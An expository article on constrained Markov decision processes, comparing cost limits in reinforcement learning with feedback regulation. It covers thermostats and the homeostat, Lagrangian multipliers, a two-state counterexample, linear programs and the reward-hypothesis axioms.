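# Constrained Markov decision processes: do limits bring regulation back to reward maximization?

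## Holding a quantity within limits and maximizing a reward

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of a decision-maker that acts in steps, collecting as much reward as it can while keeping one or more quantities, called costs, under a stated threshold. Operations researchers developed the model for problems such as machine maintenance. It is now also used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning has no thresholds, and the agent maximizes a single number, so more reward is always better.

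Regulation, an older approach in engineering, holds a quantity near a value or within a range without maximizing anything. A thermostat, the governor on a steam engine and the human body's control of blood sugar all work this way. Adding a threshold on a cost to reward maximization seems to bring regulation back. Whether it does depends on how the limit enters the mathematics and on what happens to it after training ends.

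### Negative feedback

Regulation works by negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers an action that reduces it. The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained this with two machines in *Design for a Brain* (1952). In James Watt's governor, a steam engine spins a pair of weights. When the engine speeds up, the weights fly further apart, which closes the throttle, so less steam flows and the engine slows. A thermostat heats a water bath more strongly when the bath cools and less strongly when it warms. Regulation depends on the direction of this effect. If someone assembles the thermostat with one component reversed, a small chill weakens the heating and the temperature runs away. Ashby remarked that nobody could then put a limit on its future temperatures without considering facts such as the melting point of the solder.

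Control engineers call the temperature the device should hold, say 20°, the set point. The measured value is what the thermometer reads, and the error is the set point minus the measured value. The correction is the heating done in response to the error. A disturbance is anything from outside that pushes the temperature away from the set point, like an open window or a cold night.

The obvious rule, making the correction proportional to the error, can leave a system short of its target. Suppose the target for a room is 20°, the room would settle at 10° without heating, and each unit of heater power raises its temperature by one degree. If the heater delivers one unit of power per degree of error, the room settles at 15°, where the error of 5° produces exactly the 5 units needed to hold that temperature. Holding 20° would take 10 units, but at 20° the error is zero, so the heater delivers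 no power. A stronger response reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. With four units per degree the room settles at 18°, and with nine it settles at 19°.

In their textbook chapter *PID Control*, Åström and Hägglund (2006) get the same 50 percent shortfall from the general formula when the controller and the process both have a gain of one. They also explain why engineers don't raise the gain until the error vanishes. Real processes respond with a delay, so a strong correction arrives late and overshoots, and a high gain passes measurement noise through to the heater.

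An engineer could instead add a constant 10 units of power, whatever the error. This keeps the room at exactly 20°, but only in the weather for which the constant was chosen. On a night when the unheated room would fall to 5°, the same constant plus the original one unit per degree of error keeps it at only 17.5°.

Integral action removes the offset by accumulating the error. Suppose the heater delivers one unit of power per degree of error, plus the amount in a running store that grows each hour by the current error. The room starts at 15° with an error of 5. An hour later the store holds 5 and the room is at 17.5°, then at 18.75°, and the error keeps halving toward zero as the store approaches 10 units, the power needed to hold 20°. On the cold night the store climbs to 15 without anyone adjusting the controls. In general, if such a system settles, it must settle at zero error, because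 a constant error above zero would keep the store growing and the correction would keep changing. Early makers of these controllers sold the feature as "automatic reset" because it resets the constant that an engineer would otherwise have to reset.

Correcting for accumulated error can introduce a new problem. In *Integral action*, a set of Stanford lecture slides, the electrical engineer Stephen Boyd shows a heater whose error dies away very slowly when the accumulated term has a small weight and oscillates when the weight is large. This matters for reinforcement learning because the usual rule for adjusting a penalty during training is integral control with the cost limit as its set point, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

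### Essential variables and the homeostat

Ashby wanted to explain how a brain could be a machine and still produce behaviour that suits its surroundings, and he based his explanation on limits. Every species, he wrote, has some variables that are closely tied to survival. Shortening a man's hair from four inches to one is trivial, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he soon dies. Ashby called variables like blood pressure essential variables, and he defined survival as a course of behaviour that takes none of them outside given limits. He considered behaviour adaptive if it keeps them within those limits.

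Ashby's first example was blood glucose. Below about 0.06 percent the tissues starve, and above about 0.18 percent other harm follows. When the level falls, adrenaline makes the liver release sugar, and appetite rises. When the level climbs, insulin makes the liver take sugar back, and past the upper limit the kidneys excrete it. Ashby then extended the idea from the body's internal processes to learned behaviour. A kitten meeting its first fire may walk into it or sit so far away that it stays cold. An experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up, which keeps its skin at a moderate temperature.

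On this account, all values within the limits are equally good for survival, so a glucose level in the exact middle is no better than one nearer the edge. A great deal of activity may go into keeping a few variables steady, and Ashby held that this activity matters only insofar as it helps keep them constant. He was less sure how widely the definition applied. He asked whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was therefore better adapted than Archimedes, said the question had no easy answer, and proposed the definition mainly for simpler creatures.

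To test his reasoning, Ashby built a machine called the homeostat. It had four units, each with a pivoting magnet. Each magnet's deviation from its central position set the strength of a current that pushed on the magnets in the other three units. Depending on the wiring, the magnets either settled at the centre and resisted being moved, or swung away faster and faster.

The wiring could change. Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, which gave 390,625 combinations, and Ashby took the electrical values behind them from a published table of random numbers. Ordinary feedback controlled a unit's magnet, with no change to the wiring, unless the magnet swung about 45° from the centre. The switch then kept stepping until some setting brought the magnet back. In one run with a single unit, Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the magnet swung past the limit, and the first new setting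 happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before a fourth was stable.

Ashby called such a system ultrastable and explained it with an automatic pilot. If a mechanic connects an ordinary autopilot to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will keep making each roll worse. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, until the deviation crossed the limit. It would then switch to other connections. The homeostat rejected settings that led across the limit and kept the first one that did not, without comparing it with other stable settings.

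### Reward, cost and limit

Reinforcement learning starts from a different object. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward for each step. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It is deterministic if it always takes the same action in a given state, and randomized if it draws the action by chance. The usual measure of a policy π is its expected discounted return,

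J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over everything chance might do. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Solving the problem means finding the policy with the highest J.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, made a strong claim for this set-up, known as the reward hypothesis. In the wording that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) examines, the hypothesis is that everything "we mean by goals and purposes" can be understood as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. This includes keeping a temperature near 20°, since a designer can write a reward that peaks there and falls off on both sides. The hypothesis rules out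 any purpose that needs two separate numbers.

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, has two or more. Each step brings a reward and also a cost, which could be wear on a robot's joints or a collision. The expected discounted total of the cost is J_C(π), computed just like J(π), and the problem is to

maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the limit. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, notes that every ordinary Markov decision process is a CMDP with no limits in it, and that the CMDP goes directly against the narrow reading of Sutton's hypothesis, on which one reward function always suffices. His examples include a government that wants to contain a virus and keep the economy going, and a car that has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort.

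Problems of this kind are older than reinforcement learning. Derman (1963), in *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, sought the maintenance rule that maximizes a machine's time between replacements while keeping the probability of certain kinds of failure under a bound. Kolesar (1967), in *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, found that for equipment that ages, the best rule under such a bound is simple and partly random. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the systematic study of the subject to a chapter in Derman's 1970 textbook, and Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* became the standard reference. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted the model later, mostly under the name of safe reinforcement learning, and now apply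 it to robots, driving and the training of language models.

### What a limit applies to

The formula above limits only the average, so individual runs can exceed the limit. Without discounting, a delivery robot that may bump into furniture ten times per run on average could toss a coin before each run to choose between a slow route with no bumps and a fast route with twenty. It would meet its limit even though half its runs would have double the allowed average. Likewise, a heating system required to keep a house at 20° on average could hold it at 10° in half of all winters and at 30° in the rest.

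Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect seven ways of writing a limit. For regulation, three of them matter most:

- A limit on the average over runs: the expected total cost is at most d.
- A limit on each run: the total cost is at most d with probability one.
- A limit at every moment: the cost of each single step is at most d, again with probability one.

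If every run stays within a total of ten bumps, the average does too, but the coin-tossing robot shows that the average can stay within ten even when some runs exceed it. A limit at every moment is different from both. If at most one bump is allowed in any minute, a robot that has ten bumps in one minute and none afterwards breaks the rule while staying within a total of ten, whereas one bump a minute for twenty minutes follows the rule but doubles the total. A thermostat's limit applies at every moment, since it acts on the current temperature. Most of the well-known algorithms in safe reinforcement learning limit the average instead. Wachi and colleagues attribute the popularity of this approach to the fact that an expected total of costs has the same mathematical structure as an expected total of rewards.

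An average limit can still give some protection in single runs. The probability of ever entering a forbidden state is at most the expected number of visits to such states. If a policy keeps the expected number of visits to 0.01, the probability that a run enters a forbidden state is at most 1%.

Dynamic programming, the classical method for solving these problems, relies on Bellman's principle of optimality, which holds that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal from wherever the plan has led. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) reports that under a limit on expected frequencies, the only optimal policy can violate this principle, and that limits on each run do not have this drawback. The violation can arise because, under an average limit, how much cost the robot may run up after tails depends on what it would have done after heads.

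### Putting a price on the cost

The standard way to solve a CMDP moves the limit into the objective. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where the multiplier λ, which is never negative, is a price per unit of cost. Imagine an opponent who sees the agent's policy and picks λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy's expected cost is above d, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can push L down without end by raising λ. If the cost is below d, any positive λ would only add to L, so the opponent sets λ to zero and L is just the reward. The agent's best policy against this opponent is therefore the solution of the constrained problem. A limit that the best policy meets with room to spare is slack, and it has a price of zero. A thermostat does the same in a warm room: it leaves the heating off.

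If λ is fixed at some value, say 2, instead of being chosen by an opponent, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the limit d no longer affects which policy is best. The agent then maximizes the expected total reward minus twice the expected total cost. As long as both totals use the same discount factor, this is an ordinary Markov decision process whose reward at each step is r − 2c, where r and c are the original reward and cost of that step. If some action earns five units of reward per unit of cost and has no other effect, the agent will take it as often as it can, whatever limit the designer had in mind.

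The constrained problem and the weighted sum are closely related, but they differ in whether λ can change. Szepesvári shows that fixing λ can fail even at exactly the right value. A fixed λ also has the same weakness as the constant 10 units in the cold room, because a designer chose it for one set of conditions and nothing adjusts it when they change.

### Four questions for each case

The word "constraint" covers all of these arrangements, from a penalty fixed before training to a device that acts every second, so calling a system constrained does not tell us whether it regulates anything. This report uses the four questions below to compare the cases that follow, though they are not a standard test from the literature.

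1. Is there no credit for going beyond the limit? Under a limit of ten, a CMDP treats a cost of nine and a cost of two as equally acceptable and decides between them on reward alone. A weighted sum with a positive λ pays for every further unit saved, and so gives the agent a reason to go on cutting the cost long after it is low enough.

2. Does something measure the limited quantity and correct it in operation, meaning after training, when the agent is in use? Many methods adjust λ throughout training and then discard it. The finished policy may still react to what it observes, as a robot does that slows down near furniture. But if the floor becomes slippery and bumps double, a regulator needs some path by which the extra bumps change what the robot does.

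3. Can enough reward buy a violation? In a weighted sum it always can, at the exchange rate λ. In a CMDP no amount of reward excuses a policy whose expected cost is above d, provided that some policy meets the limit at all. With a limit on the average there is a loophole, since a lucrative violation in one run is allowed if other runs are cheap enough to make up for it.

4. Would a fixed reward on the same states produce the same behaviour? An agent with a reward that peaks at 20° might well heat a room just as a thermostat does, so a yes here does not mean that nothing is regulating. It means that the limit was a convenient way of writing down something one number could also express. The words "on the same states" matter, because designers can add a record to what the agent observes, such as how much of its cost budget is left, and a fixed reward can do more with that record than without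 it.

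## A two-state problem that no fixed weighting solves

The smallest case has two states and one decision. Szepesvári constructed it in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* to show that a limit can require behaviour that no fixed weighted sum singles out.

### The problem

The states are L (left) and R (right). In L the agent can stay or move to R, and in R it can only stay. Each step gives two rewards, and the agent maximizes the first subject to a limit on the second. The second reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so the limit is a floor.

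- Staying in L brings 0 of both rewards.
- Staying in R brings 1 of both.
- Moving from L to R brings +1 of the first reward and −1 of the second.

The expected second reward must be at least 0. The discount factor is zero, so only the first step counts.

Suppose the agent starts in L with probability 0.75 and in R otherwise, and let p be the probability that it stays when it is in L. Then

expected first reward = 0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 1 − 0.75p,

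expected second reward = −0.75(1 − p) + 0.25 = 0.75p − 0.5.

The second line reaches 0 when p is 2/3. Since the first line falls as p rises, the best policy stays with probability 2/3 and earns 0.5. A deterministic agent can only always move, which breaks the limit, or always stay, which earns 0.25, half of what the randomized policy earns.

The floor holds only on average. Under the best policy, a quarter of runs start in R and score +1 on the second reward, half start in L and stay for a score of 0, and a quarter start in L and move for a score of −1. The runs that start in R offset the runs that move. Once the agent knows it is in L, its expected second reward is −1/3, and a floor applied from then on would force it to stay every time.

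### Every weight picks an extreme

If a fixed weight λ replaces the floor, the agent maximizes the first reward plus λ times the second. In L, staying is then worth 0 and moving is worth 1 − λ. When λ is below 1, the agent always moves, and the second reward averages −0.5. When λ is above 1, it always stays, and the first reward drops to 0.25. When λ is exactly 1, both actions are worth 0, so the agent is indifferent among all policies.

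| Policy in L | First reward | Second reward | Weighted sum, λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay with probability 2/3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always stay | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

A different fixed reward on these states would not help, because it would still assign one value to staying in L and one to moving. If the values differ, the agent always takes the better action, and if they are equal, it is indifferent again. A designer could get the right behaviour by showing the agent a die roll before it acts and rewarding it for staying on one to four and moving on five or six. But this adds the roll to the state, and the designer must already know that the probability of staying should be 2/3.

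The constrained agent and the fixed-weight agent also respond differently to large rewards. If moving from L gave a reward of 100 instead of 1, the constrained agent would still stay with probability 2/3, because the floor applies only to the second reward. The fixed-weight agent would always move unless the weight was at least 100. The constrained agent also gains nothing by exceeding the floor, so the second reward of 0.25 from always staying is no better for it than one exactly at the floor.

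### Occupancy measures and the linear program

The same thing happens in larger problems, and the reason is easiest to see if we describe a policy by where the agent spends its time. The occupancy measure of a policy lists, for every state s and action a, the discounted share of time that the agent spends in s taking a:

ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to one. The expected total of any reward r is then the sum of ν(s, a) r(s, a) over all pairs, divided by 1 − γ. Each share is multiplied by a constant, so the total is linear in the shares, whether r is the first reward, the second reward or any weighted sum of the two.

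Only some lists of shares are possible. None can be negative, and the time spent in a state has to equal what the starting distribution μ contributes plus what flows in from other states:

Σₐ ν(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) ν(s′, a′),

where the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. These conditions are linear too, and so are the limits. A CMDP is therefore a linear program, a kind of problem that standard software solves efficiently.

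In the two-state problem γ is zero, so nothing flows into either state from earlier steps. The shares for staying in L and moving from L add up to 0.75, and the share for R is 0.25. The floor requires the share for moving to be no larger than the share for R. In the best solution the share for moving is 0.25, which leaves 0.5 for staying. The probability of staying in L is then 0.5/0.75, or 2/3, as before.

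The same division recovers a memoryless policy from any occupancy measure. So for any policy that depends on the whole history, some memoryless policy has the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected totals. If the limit is on the average and the model of the world is correct, an agent gains nothing by keeping track of past costs.

The possible occupancy measures form a flat-sided shape whose corners are deterministic policies. A fixed weighting is a linear function on this shape, so at least one corner maximizes it and randomization is never needed. A limit cuts off part of the shape and creates new corners where the cut crosses an edge. Each new corner is a mixture of the deterministic policies at the two ends of that edge. In the two-state problem, the shape is a line segment from "always move" to "always stay", and the floor cuts it two thirds of the way along.

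A problem with n limits always has an optimal policy that randomizes in at most n states, a result Szepesvári takes from Altman's book. With one limit, even a problem with thousands of states needs randomization in at most one of them.

Designers may still want to avoid that coin toss. Szepesvári notes that random decisions by a website or a self-driving car are hard to justify, because someone has to explain them afterwards. But forbidding randomization can make the problem much harder. Eugene Feinberg proved in 2000 that even checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in all large cases.

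The proof uses the classic problem of finding a round trip that visits each of N towns exactly once. Each town is a state, each road out of it is an action, and the agent earns 1 whenever it leaves home. A deterministic policy that returns home every m steps earns 1 + γᵐ + γ²ᵐ and so on, which equals 1/(1 − γᵐ). A lower and an upper limit can together fix this total at 1/(1 − γᴺ), which only a round trip through all N towns achieves.

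### The right price without the right policy

For any multiplier, or weight on the second reward, the highest weighted sum is an upper bound on what the constrained agent can earn. A policy that respects the floor has a second reward of at least zero, so adding a multiple of it cannot lower the score. In the table, the bound is 0.75 at a weight of 0.5, 0.5 at a weight of 1, and 0.75 at a weight of 2. The lowest possible bound is 0.5, which is also what the best constrained policy earns, so the duality gap is zero. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, gives the general result for CMDPs where some policy meets every limit with room to spare.

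The weight of 1 is also the rate at which the agent's first reward rises as the floor is lowered. Lowering the floor from 0 to −0.1 lets the agent move more often and raises its first reward from 0.5 to 0.6. Economists call this rate the shadow price of the limit.

So a weight of 1 is the optimal multiplier and gives the correct value, but it doesn't determine the policy. All policies score 0.5 at that weight, including the one that always moves and breaks the limit. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that one can find the optimal multiplier and then solve an ordinary Markov decision process.

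His analogy is rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each option a third of the time, Alice breaks even whatever she does, so she might as well always play rock. But Bob can then switch to paper and win every round. To leave Bob nothing to exploit, Alice must also pick each option a third of the time. In the two-state problem, the opponent picks λ. If the agent always moves, the opponent raises λ to 2 and the score falls from 0.5 to 0. If the agent always stays, the opponent lowers λ to 0.5 and the score falls to 0.375. The policy that stays with probability 2/3 scores 0.5 whatever λ the opponent picks.

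When the duality gap is zero, adjusting the multipliers therefore gives the optimal value of the CMDP, but getting the policy takes a further step, such as averaging the policies that appear during the adjustment. Rawat writes that a zero gap allows an exact solution of the CMDP by adjusting the multipliers, even when a neural network represents the policy, up to the error of that representation. This is right about the value, but not about the policy without the further step.

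Szepesvári concludes that CMDPs differ from ordinary Markov decision processes, and that the reward hypothesis is too restrictive for problems with limits. He is less critical of the hypothesis as research advice. An algorithm can solve a CMDP by improving the policy for the current weights while continually adjusting those weights, so methods for a single reward remain useful, and he recommends understanding the single-reward problem first. Researchers have since examined which axioms of rational choice a limit violates.

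The example refutes the narrow claim that one fixed reward on the same states is always enough, but it depends on applying the floor to an average. If every run had to score at least 0, the agent could never move from L, and any weight above 1 would produce that behaviour. In this problem, a fixed reward can therefore reproduce the stricter limit, which is closer to a thermostat's, but not the limit on the average.

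### An engine, a factory and a highway network

Two examples in Rawat's survey show the same pattern in problems where the future matters. In one, an operator runs an engine whose mileage is either low or high and may spend at most 20 percent of discounted time replacing it. The best deterministic policy within this budget never replaces the engine and earns 3.45. The linear program's policy replaces a high-mileage engine with probability 0.41, uses the whole budget and earns 4.67. The shadow price of 6.09 multiplied by the budget of 0.2 gives the entire difference of 1.22.

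The other example is a factory with a carbon budget. The state is an inventory of zero to eight units and a demand level that switches between low and high, which makes 18 states. Each day the factory makes up to three units with either dirty or clean energy. A unit sells for 10. Making it with dirty energy costs 2 and emits 3 tons of carbon dioxide, while clean energy costs 5 and emits half a ton. Rawat set the budget at 31.35 discounted tons, 30 percent of what the most profitable policy emits, and compared the exact solution with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience. One version of Q-learning ignored the budget, and the other had a penalty on emissions that rose while emissions were over budget and fell while they were under. Each version ran ten times, and the table gives averages with standard errors.

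| Method | Profit | Emissions | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution (linear program) | 186.4 | 31.35 | 1.20 |
| Q-learning without a budget | 257.8 ± 3.2 | 99.08 ± 2.62 | none |
| Q-learning with an adjusted penalty | 178.4 ± 4.0 | 28.44 ± 3.60 | 1.40 |

The shadow price is 1.20 per ton because clean energy costs 3 more per unit and saves 2.5 tons. In every state, dirty energy is cheaper at a fixed price below 1.20, clean energy is cheaper above it, and the two cost the same at exactly 1.20. This choice has the same structure as the one between moving and staying, but with 18 states instead of two. The exact solution randomizes between dirty and clean energy in a single state.

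Q-learning ended with a deterministic approximation of this policy, and its multiplier settled about 17 percent too high. The learned policy earned 4 percent less than the exact solution, though Rawat attributes part of the gap to ending the simulated runs after 100 days. Average emissions were within the budget, but with a standard error of 3.60 over ten runs, at least one run must have exceeded it.

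Arizona applied a program of this kind to its roads in 1980. Golabi, Kulkarni and Way (1982), in *A Statewide Pavement Management System*, describe a model that produced maintenance policies for each mile of a 7,400-mile network. They report that it saved $14 million in fiscal year 1980–81, almost a third of the state's road preservation budget, and they forecast savings of $101 million over the following four years.

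According to the Federal Highway Administration's *Pavement Management Rehabilitation Programming* (1983), the state divided its roads into one-mile segments and sorted them into nine categories by traffic and climate. It also gave each segment one of 120 condition states, based mainly on roughness and cracking. The limits were network-wide standards that set a minimum percentage of roads in acceptable condition and a maximum percentage in unacceptable condition. The linear program minimized the cost of keeping the network at these standards, as *20/30 Hindsight* (1996) explains. Engineers could also start with a given budget and ask what standards it would buy.

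The solutions were randomized, which is less strange for a road network than for a single agent. If the policy resurfaces a road in some condition with probability 0.3, the department can resurface 30 percent of the miles in that condition, and the limit then applies to an average over real roads in a single year. Someone still has to choose which miles, and Medury and Madanat (2013), in *Incorporating Network Considerations into Pavement Management Systems*, count this as a weakness of the method because turning the percentages into decisions about particular roads takes engineering judgment or extra software.

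Arizona's crews also measured roughness and cracking across the network every year, which gave the state part of what a regulator needs. But the linear program didn't respond to those measurements by itself, so if roads wore out faster than the model assumed, engineers had to update the model and solve it again. The state later moved to commercial software when it wanted the system to support routine maintenance as well (Zaghloul, Helali and Bekheet, 2006, *Development and Implementation of Arizona Department of Transportation (ADOT) Pavement Management System*).

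### When a fixed weight is enough

A fixed weight does work if the constrained problem has a single best policy and that policy is deterministic. The policy is then a corner of the original solid, and some weight makes it the only maximizer. For instance, if the floor in the two-state problem is raised from 0 to 0.25, only the policy of always staying meets it. Any weight above 1 produces this policy, so the designer doesn't need to choose the weight precisely.

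A weight nearly suffices when the threshold is close to one of these extremes. With a floor of 0.2, the best policy stays with probability 0.93 and earns 0.30. A weight above 1 makes the agent stay every time and earn 0.25, only slightly less. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) explain that the same holds in larger problems. When a threshold is near the highest or lowest value that any policy can reach, one of the rewards dominates, and maximizing a single reward comes close to the constrained solution. They also found that the benchmark thresholds Calian and colleagues introduced in 2020 for a widely used set of simulated control tasks were extreme, and had been chosen that way to avoid unstable training. Good results at those thresholds are therefore weak evidence about performance in the middle of the range.

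For that range, Moskovitz and colleagues assembled tasks in which simulated robots had to walk or reach for a target under limits on height, speed or the torque on their joints. An agent with a fixed multiplier scored below their own method on all of these tasks. The result agrees with the theory, but some of the shortfall could come from a slightly wrong weight, because they estimated the "optimal" multiplier by averaging the final values from unstable training runs.

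A third way to make a fixed weight work is to reward the agent for being unpredictable. Many reinforcement learning algorithms add an entropy bonus, which is larger the more evenly the agent spreads its choices. For the choice in L, the entropy is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

This is zero when the agent always does the same thing and highest at even odds. With a bonus of strength τ, the agent in L chooses p to maximize

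(1 − p)(1 − λ) + τ H(p).

Setting the derivative to zero gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = (λ − 1) / τ.

Because H is strictly curved, there is exactly one solution for every weight, and the tie between policies disappears. The best constrained policy has p = 2/3, so p/(1 − p) is 2 and the weight has to be

λ = 1 + τ ln 2.

With τ = 0.1 this is about 1.069. An agent that maximizes the fixed sum plus the bonus then stays with probability 2/3, meets the floor exactly and earns the full 0.5.

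The narrow reading of the reward hypothesis still fails, because the bonus depends on the agent's action probabilities and not only on the state and the action it takes. A weak bonus also makes the policy very sensitive to the weight. With τ = 0.1, setting the weight 0.01 too high raises the probability of staying from 0.67 to 0.69, but with τ = 0.01 the same error raises it to 0.84. A strong bonus reduces this sensitivity, but in larger problems it also adds randomness in states where one action is clearly better.

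### The same weight in a different world

If the agent starts in L with probability 0.9 instead of 0.75, fewer runs start in R to offset those in which the agent moves, and the expected second reward becomes 0.9p − 0.8. The floor of 0 now requires the agent to stay with probability 8/9.

An agent that keeps its old policy of 2/3 gets a second reward of −0.2, which breaks the limit. Its first reward is 0.4, twice the 0.2 that the best permitted policy earns, so the first reward gives no sign of a problem. The old policy correctly solved a constrained problem, but after training it is only a fixed probability, with no mechanism for detecting that the second reward has dropped.

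Without the bonus, the optimal multiplier is still 1, as it is for every starting probability between 0.5 and 1. The required policy changed and the multiplier didn't, because the multiplier never determined the policy in the first place. With the bonus, the weight does determine the policy, so the weight has to change. At p = 8/9 the ratio p/(1 − p) is 8, and the weight becomes

λ = 1 + τ ln 8.

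For τ = 0.1 it rises from 1.069 to 1.208. A designer who had calculated the first value correctly would now have the wrong one, just as the engineer's constant 10 units of heat suited only one kind of weather.

Feedback could set the new weight without anyone calculating it. Suppose a monitor measures the average second reward while the agent is in use and, after each round, raises the weight by a tenth of any shortfall. The first shortfall of 0.2 raises the weight from 1.069 to 1.089. The agent then stays with probability 0.71, and the shortfall shrinks to 0.16. The weight keeps rising until the shortfall is gone, at 1.208. This is integral control with the floor as its set point, and it would work equally well for a starting probability of 0.8 or 0.95.

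It works smoothly here because the bonus lets a small change in the weight cause a small change in the policy. Without the bonus, the agent jumps from always moving to always staying as the weight crosses 1. In a similar one-state problem that Szepesvári simulated, the policy kept swinging between its extremes when the weight changed more slowly than the policy.

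## Whether a limit can count as a goal

No fixed reward solves the two-state problem, but a defender of the reward hypothesis could reply that a limit on an average was never a coherent goal. Judging that reply requires a definition of a coherent goal that doesn't mention reward. Bowling and colleagues offer one, treating a goal as a ranking of prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over histories, and a history lists everything the agent observes and does. They prove that a reward can express such a ranking exactly when the ranking satisfies five axioms.

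### The five axioms

The first four come from the theory of choice under risk that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Several concern mixtures, in which the flip of a possibly biased coin determines which of two prospects you get.

- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
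- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third prospect, in the same proportions, doesn't change their order.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two prospects multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that step.

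Continuity allows a ranking of outcomes to be expressed in numbers. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) give the best outcome a value of 1 and the worst a value of 0. To value any other outcome, they find a gamble between the best and the worst that is as good as that outcome, and use the gamble's probability of yielding the best. Independence then makes the value of a gamble equal to the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

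The fifth axiom splits the value of a whole history into steps. If u is the value of a history, t is a step and h is whatever follows it, then

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h),

where r is the reward and the discount factor γ may now differ from step to step. Without this axiom every history would still have a value, but the reward for a step could depend on everything that came before it.

The theorem holds in both directions, so if a ranking breaks even one of the axioms, no reward of this kind expresses it. Bowling and colleagues provide a version of the theorem in the proof checker Lean.

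### Two counterexamples

Suppose we represent each prospect by two numbers, its expected reward and the expected value of a second quantity, and require the second number to be at least 0. Then any prospect that meets this limit ranks above any that doesn't, and among those that meet it, higher expected reward is better.

Independence is the first axiom to fail. The prospect (1, 0) ranks above (2, −1) because (2, −1) is below the floor. Mixing each evenly with (0, 1) turns the first into (0.5, 0.5) and the second into (1, 0). Both mixtures meet the floor, so the order reverses because the second has more reward.

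The ranking violates continuity, which requires some mixture of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. From best to worst, (2, 0), (1, 0) and (3, −1) rank in that order. A mixture that gives (2, 0) with probability p and (3, −1) otherwise has a second quantity of −(1 − p). If p is less than 1, the mixture is below the floor and ranks below (1, 0). If p is 1, the mixture is (2, 0), which ranks above (1, 0), so no value of p makes the mixture and (1, 0) equally good.

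Bowling and colleagues use an agent that moves left or right twice, which gives four histories with these pairs of totals: LL (1, −1), LR (0, −1), RL (1, −1) and RR (0, 1). Their counterexample to independence is correct, but their counterexample to continuity contains a slip. They use RR as the lowest-ranked prospect and call it infeasible, although its second total is 1 and they had just treated it as feasible. With the numbers in their table, RR ties with the middle prospect and continuity holds. Replacing RR with LL fixes the counterexample, and the theorem doesn't depend on it.

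The other three axioms are compatible with a limit. A limit by itself doesn't rank two prospects that both violate it, so a designer who wants completeness has to add a rule, for instance that a smaller shortfall is better. Transitivity then holds too. When γ = 1, the fifth axiom requires indifference between two coin tosses, one between "t then A" and B, the other between "t then B" and A. Each toss contains t, A and B once, with the same weights, so the expected reward and the expected second quantity are the same for both tosses. The argument works for any γ as long as both totals use the same discounting.

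### Giving up the limit or the axioms

Bowling and colleagues conclude that CMDPs do not always fit their notion of goals and purposes. On this reading, someone who insists on a limit on an average wants something incoherent. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the best reason for thinking so in their defence of independence. Suppose someone has already tossed the coin but is still covering it. If it landed heads, you get the third prospect whatever you choose. Your choice matters only if it landed tails, so you should choose as if it had. In the example above, this means choosing (1, 0). The constrained agent instead chooses (2, −1) because it counts on the surplus that heads would bring, but if the coin landed tails, it has a shortfall and no surplus to offset it.

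How much this matters depends on what the average is taken over. In Arizona's road network, the good miles that exceed the requirement and the bad miles that fall short of it both exist. The independence axiom is about gambles, so it doesn't apply to shares of a network. A fleet of delivery robots is similar. But for a single robot on a single run, the average is over possible runs, and the surplus that offsets a shortfall is only in runs that didn't happen.

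The other reading is that the axioms are too strong. David Abel, who helped to prove the theorem, moves toward this reading in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024). He and his co-authors point out that completeness excludes values that people cannot compare, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and a breakfast. They recommend treating reward as one of several languages for goals, and they list constraints among the alternatives.

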